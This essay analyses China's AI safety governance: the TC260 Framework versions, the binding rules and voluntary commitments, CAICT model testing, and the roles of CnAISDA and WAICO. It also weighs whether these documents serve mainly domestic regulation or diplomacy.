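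Officials and their advisers present control over content as a defence. In 2024 TC260 warned of "cognitive warfare", in which fake news and social media bots are used to interfere in another country's internal affairs. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a national security think tank, argues similarly in an interview covered by Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. She says that the United States has included cognitive warfare in its military planning since 2015, and that ideologically slanted AI models now extend its reach. This may justify watching for foreign propaganda, but it does not explain why a Chinese artist's work should count as extremism.

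Even concern about loss of control can be partly political. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's. An expert in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies Xi's July 2026 speech as his first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as international researchers understand it. Protecting the public and protecting the Party would often lead to the same rules, such as requiring an emergency switch, but would lead to different rules for a system that its operators fully control and use to monitor citizens.

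### Limits on the state

Critics' main objection is that the ethics texts omit independent oversight, limits on state surveillance and remedies for people the state has harmed. Colville argues that parts of the Chinese state's approach to AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", and that AI which helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion is itself a catastrophic risk.

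Some Chinese legal scholars want to fill these gaps. In April 2026 a Nanjing University group led by Chen Kun published a draft basic law on AI. It would restrict the state's use of AI, give rights to the people affected and prohibit large-scale unlawful surveillance. In an essay summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences calls for legislation to stop AI from inappropriately expanding the power of public as well as private bodies. He criticises the present rules for weak implementation and unclear authority.

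These proposals are more specific than anything in the ethics texts, although the word "unlawful" in the Nanjing draft leaves the same opening for the police as "illegal" does in the Governance Principles.

Independent oversight is also limited. The ethics review rules of April 2026 require universities, research institutes and companies to set up their own review committees. Outside service centres can review projects instead, but CAICT, which is under the industry ministry, is considering setting one up itself.

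The fullest Chinese defence of the rules is an article in *Science* by a group of lawyers and company experts, including Zhou and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argue that the rules favour innovation because they focus on public services and exempt scientific research and open-source models. They also want simpler rules, more evidence from developers about the safety of advanced systems, and a more cautious approach to frontier models. Their defence responds to critics who think China regulates AI too heavily, but doesn't address the criticism that the rules leave the state too free.

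### Whether guidance becomes duty

If officials regard severe risks as a priority, they should eventually turn the Framework's advice into obligations. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn it into binding standards and other regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary framework. The main measures had reached these stages when last reported:

| Measure | Stage | New duty for developers | Main concern |
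|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI safety standards | Effective date 1 November 2025 | Yes, through filing with the CAC | Political and other illegal content |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | In effect by October 2025 | Yes | Content |
| Ethics review measures | Final version issued 2 April 2026 | Yes, review committees | Research ethics |
| Rule on AI companions | In force from 15 July 2026 | Yes | Emotional harm and children |
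| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Adopted 28 October 2025 | No | State support and oversight |
| AI Safety Standards System | Version 1.0 of January 2025, no update by spring 2026 | No, a plan for standards | Risks in Framework 1.0 |
| Standard for grading risks | Priority for drafting in April 2026 | Not yet | Risks of all kinds, by severity |

TC260 started quickly, publishing the draft standards system four months after Framework 1.0 and inviting organisations to help draft the grading standard ten days after version 2.0. Progress then slowed, and by spring 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, TC260 had not updated the standards system to match version 2.0. It had just given that task to the new group that Zhou Bowen chairs, and grading AI applications came first on its list of priorities for the year.

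The Cybersecurity Law's new Article 20 promises support for AI research, data and computing power, along with better ethics guidelines and closer monitoring of risks. Concordia AI regards it as a policy signal, because it is in the law's chapter on support and promotion and creates no obligations for developers.

The ethics review measures went further. The industry ministry's 2025 draft had asked institutions to set up committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministry and nine other bodies removed that condition from the final version. Committees must review projects before they begin, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. How much the measures restrain developers will depend on details officials have not yet worked out.

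None of these measures has catastrophic risk as its main concern, and none sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop training a model or withhold it. Similarly, TC260's September 2025 guidelines on emergency response cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks in detail but do not mention loss of control. But they class a model that shares hacking techniques as a content problem, so rules that began with censorship can also reduce dangerous misuse. Concordia AI thinks the guidelines' reporting channels could eventually be used in more serious emergencies.

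Timing explains part of the difference. TC260 first described loss of control as an existing fault in September 2026, too late to expect a finished standard by December. But it has warned about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons since 2024, and in that time rules on content have advanced much further than rules on those weapons.

A comprehensive AI law could close the gap. Zhou wants it followed by a "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or use of specific high-risk systems. The government announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and in April 2026 state media published two articles opposing a unified law for now. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC, which has not hurried to issue new binding rules, uses the Framework's yearly updates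 to keep its influence.

### What developers do without a duty

Binding rules can change products quickly. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that shortly before the rule on AI companions took effect, Alibaba took the agent features of its Qwen chatbot offline until it could work out how to comply, and ByteDance did the same with Doubao. Guidance puts less pressure on companies. Regulators use Framework 3.0 as a yardstick, and Wen Yuheng said in his state television interview that companies could win customers' trust by following it.

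Seventeen companies also signed safety commitments in December 2024, and a revised version in July 2025 added the prevention of frontier risks. According to IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), CAICT planned to follow up with the signatories through disclosure and testing.

CAICT's tests give reason for concern. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), rating nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026, but the tests it announced for the first half of that year covered only some of the new risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes an invitation to companies to register, not compulsory testing before release.

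Some developers have nonetheless become more cautious about hacking. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In a post quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company admitted that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported that Kimi, another leading Chinese model, had limits on offensive cyber use. The delay is the best evidence that a Chinese developer will accept a commercial cost for safety, though Z.ai did not refuse to release the weights.

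Other signs of change are harder to interpret. ByteDance has created a top-level department for AI data and safety, but most of the work described in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is collecting, cleaning and evaluating training data. Concordia AI's own monitoring of advanced models found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

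## The reading that the documents are mainly diplomacy

Safety language that creates few duties in China may be meant mainly for readers abroad. On this reading, Chinese officials talk about AI safety to gain influence over international rules and to pressure the United States over its export controls. The reading fits the Global AI Governance Initiative best, because the Foreign Ministry published that document for other governments.

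### The Initiative

Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas infrastructure programme. The following week Zhang (2023), China's ambassador to the United Nations, asked the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* to circulate the Initiative as a General Assembly document. He listed it under five agenda items, ranging from technology for sustainable development to cybercrime and the treaty against biological weapons. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park shortly afterwards, so China went to that meeting with a proposal of its own.

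The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mainly demands equal rights for all countries to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and calls for suppliers to obey the laws of every country they serve. It also calls for a stronger voice and more help for developing countries, and supports discussions within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. Like the ethics texts of 2019, it invokes a shared future for humanity.

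Safety takes up less of the text. The ministry calls for a testing system based on levels of risk, and for developers to keep AI under human control at all times. It doesn't specify who would run the tests or what counts as high risk. International rules would require consensus and "full respect" for differences between countries' policies, so a government that disliked a rule could probably block it or stay out. These terms protect China's own methods from outside interference, but they would do little about a dangerous model in a country that refused to cooperate.

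The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The ministry never names the United States, but it is plainly replying to those limits when it opposes disrupting the global AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The clause on social systems supports the same complaint, since it would rule out selling chips to democracies while refusing them to one-party states.

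The Framework's entry on export controls makes the meaning explicit. In version 3.0, TC260 warns that "certain countries" (个别国家) use these controls and other coercive measures to create barriers and maliciously cut the supply chain. The Initiative has a similar sentence but does not name export controls. Since 2024, TC260 has also added services to the supplies it describes as at risk.

Other countries have reason to share the worry about services. Digital Watch, a newsletter on digital policy, argues that reliance on frontier AI providers becomes a strategic vulnerability if a US security decision can cut off foreign users, and even allied institutions, overnight. It warns that Washington may also lose its allies' trust if it imposes broad restrictions.

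### CnAISDA as China's voice abroad

The Initiative did not get China into the technical talks between AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the Bletchley summit, where China signed the declaration. A year later the institutes' international network held its first meeting in San Francisco. China was not among its ten members, although some Chinese experts attended. DigiChina reports several guesses about why, including that the Chinese bureaucracy was slow, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, and that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited.

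In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA to a small group of well-connected experts who wanted a Chinese counterpart to the new institutes. Several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea at BAAI's conference in June 2024. In July the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai began to compete for the role. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

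It brings together eight existing institutions. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are academic. BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are research laboratories. CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development are under the industry ministry. The Center had previously had only a small role in international AI policy, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent industrial development and balance the safety experts. Forming a coalition also meant that the government did not have to choose a single institution.

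A government institute usually has its own staff and budget. Britain's started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees, and it tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, budget or research teams of its own. Some of its members test models, but the association does not. Its website was only in English, which is strong evidence that its intended audience was foreign.

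The name differs between the two languages as well, and so does the document that CnAISDA presented in Paris. Singer and colleagues reprint both versions of the document:

| Subject | English version | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China AI Safety and Development Association | China AI Development and Safety Research Network |
| What countries want to cooperate on | AI safety and governance | AI development and safety governance |
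| Systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Set early warning thresholds | Give early warning |
| Harmful information | Manipulation of public opinion, and disinformation | Making and spreading false information |

Singer and colleagues think the name may stress safety for foreigners and development for readers at home. The second row follows the same pattern, as the English drops "development". The third row matters most for policy, because a threshold is a fixed level that can trigger action, and the Chinese text contains no such word. Loose translation may explain some of these differences, since the one in the last row has no obvious diplomatic purpose. The Chinese version also keeps the references to existential risk and "red lines", so CnAISDA did not hide these concerns from Chinese readers.

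Singer and colleagues conclude that the association's main function is to represent China in international discussions, and that the government probably backed it mostly to take part in them. But they think the experts themselves are sincerely concerned. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who spoke at the launch, had told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The audience was almost entirely Chinese, so he was not saying it just to please foreigners.

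Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicly champions CnAISDA, combines concern about AI risks with national interest. In an article for the *South China Morning Post*, she urged the leading AI powers to work together on catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source models, in which Chinese companies are strong, against warnings from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which the same three authors published in AI Frontiers after the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, reports that an official of the state planning agency had publicly confirmed the government's backing for CnAISDA, but that it still had no dedicated staff or budget. CnAISDA had reissued the Chinese companies' safety commitments under its own name, though without DeepSeek, which had signed the first version. The article says that CnAISDA had "so far taken little substantive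 action" on risks of global scale. One of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had done more. It published tests of the severe risks of Chinese and foreign models with Concordia AI, and it used software from the British institute.

### WAICO and Xi's speech

China has since used its diplomacy to promote a much larger body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang announced support for it at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai and names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among its founding members. WAICO's stated aims are to make AI beneficial, safe and fair and to promote its "healthy and orderly development".

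Xi spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), he asked countries to keep AI secure and controllable and to recognise the UN's important role. He also urged them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", another reference to export controls. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years. China will also set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. All these pledges would spread the use of AI, and none concerns testing advanced models.

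In September 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that WAICO would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. This has come only partly true. WAICO has the higher political rank. Xi announced it himself, and it is the only organisation TC260 names in the Framework's principle on international cooperation. But an organisation of 29 governments cannot represent only China. It also does not bring China closer to the foreign safety institutes, since none of the founders Xinhua names was an original member of the institutes' network. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to compare test methods with the British institute would still have to go through CnAISDA or contact the institute directly. There is little public evidence of how much of this work CnAISDA did in 2026.

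### Reactions in developing and Western countries

Leaders from developing countries praised WAICO at the conference. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Tokayev of Kazakhstan says WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. He was a guest speaking about an organisation his country had just joined, and Chinese state media chose what to report, so his praise is weak evidence of wider opinion.

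Developing countries' actions at home are better evidence. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University report for the Shanghai conference, describes a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. It also notes that President Lula of Brazil has repeatedly criticised big technology companies for monopolising AI. The Initiative's complaint about monopolies therefore has real support outside China. But a country that replaces American chips with Chinese ones still depends on a foreign supplier, and the Fudan researchers warn against cooperation that creates new forms of dependency.

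WAICO also fits awkwardly with what some of these countries have asked for. According to the Fudan report, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and China, rejected duplication in global AI governance and wanted the UN to remain at its centre. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did call WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative. However, China had supported talks in 2023 on an institution within the UN framework, but in 2026 it founded an independent organisation in Shanghai.

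Western observers are more inclined to see a contest with Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, interpreted Xi's speech as a pitch to the developing world and a critique of US policy. American policymakers object to working with China for a different reason, because they think technical cooperation could improve its military capabilities. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's members, on a trade blacklist. Britain has been more open. It invited China to Bletchley despite controversy, and its institute has approached Chinese organisations.

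The United States has also made it easier for China to look like the more responsible power. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that China signed the summit's final statement while the United States and Britain did not. Signing required little of China, because the statement was mostly about development and contained no concrete safety protocols.

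### Who the Framework is for

The Framework is harder to classify. Sheehan and Singer point out that if TC260 wrote it mainly for foreigners, people should read it first as diplomacy. If TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese institutions, it is more likely to show what officials think about the risks and what standards they will set.

Some evidence suggests that the documents are meant for foreign audiences. TC260 has published an official English text with each version, and it said the first version was meant to implement the Initiative. When Xinhua announced the third version, it said the first two had that same aim. Hong Yanqing told China Daily that version 2.0 offered "a China solution" to global AI governance.

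Version 3.0 also borrows from Xi's speech. In the preface, TC260 sets out to answer four "questions of the times" about AI, presumably the four that Xi had raised in Shanghai two months earlier, on living with thinking machines, security, ethics and unequal access. The principle on international cooperation repeats his call to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards almost word for word. This doesn't prove that TC260 was writing for foreigners, because a Chinese committee also has good reason to echo Xi when addressing other Chinese officials. Praise for China's contribution to the world has a domestic audience too. Li Yangchun, whose academy helped draft version 3.0, told viewers of China Central Television that China was offering a practical reference for global AI safety governance.

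How officials released and used the Framework suggests that it was meant for a domestic audience. All three versions came out during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, which in 2026 opened in the provincial capital Jinan, according to China Daily. Sheehan and Singer call the week "a thoroughly domestic event". In 2025 China could have waited a week and presented version 2.0 at the UN General Assembly, but it used that meeting to propose helping other countries spread AI through their economies.

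Chinese standards bodies also began to use the Framework within months. SESEC thought it well suited to adoption by other countries, but expected new Chinese standards to follow it. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* classes the first version as applying mainly to the private sector. The Fudan report lists version 2.0 among China's national policies and puts WAICO and open-source cooperation under international policy. This classification is stronger evidence of a domestic purpose because the report was written for an international conference, where there was good reason to present the Framework as a contribution to the world.

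Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 is mainly for domestic use. They think it lets China lead by example abroad without working toward any specific agreement. Version 3.0 has more for foreign readers, such as the reference to WAICO and the call for consensus rules on catastrophic risks. But it still consists largely of detailed advice on building, running and using AI systems, which diplomats don't need, so Sheehan and Singer's conclusion applies to version 3.0 too.

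A text written for foreigners can also be sincere. No Chinese regulation can stop an American laboratory from losing control of a model, so a government that feared such an accident would need diplomacy. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI notes that top officials rarely use the term for a specific risk, and that its use in finance has accompanied concrete government action. Ding's warning also suited China's campaign against export controls, and he may well have meant both to raise the danger and to help that campaign.

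Diplomacy has already changed some practices inside China. The Chinese companies' safety commitments of December 2024 closely resemble those that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit that May. But according to the AI Frontiers article, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul version had fulfilled it. A more convincing sign of sincerity would be a real concession, such as letting a foreign institute test a leading Chinese model before its release. Neither WAICO's stated aims nor the pledges in Xi's speech include one.
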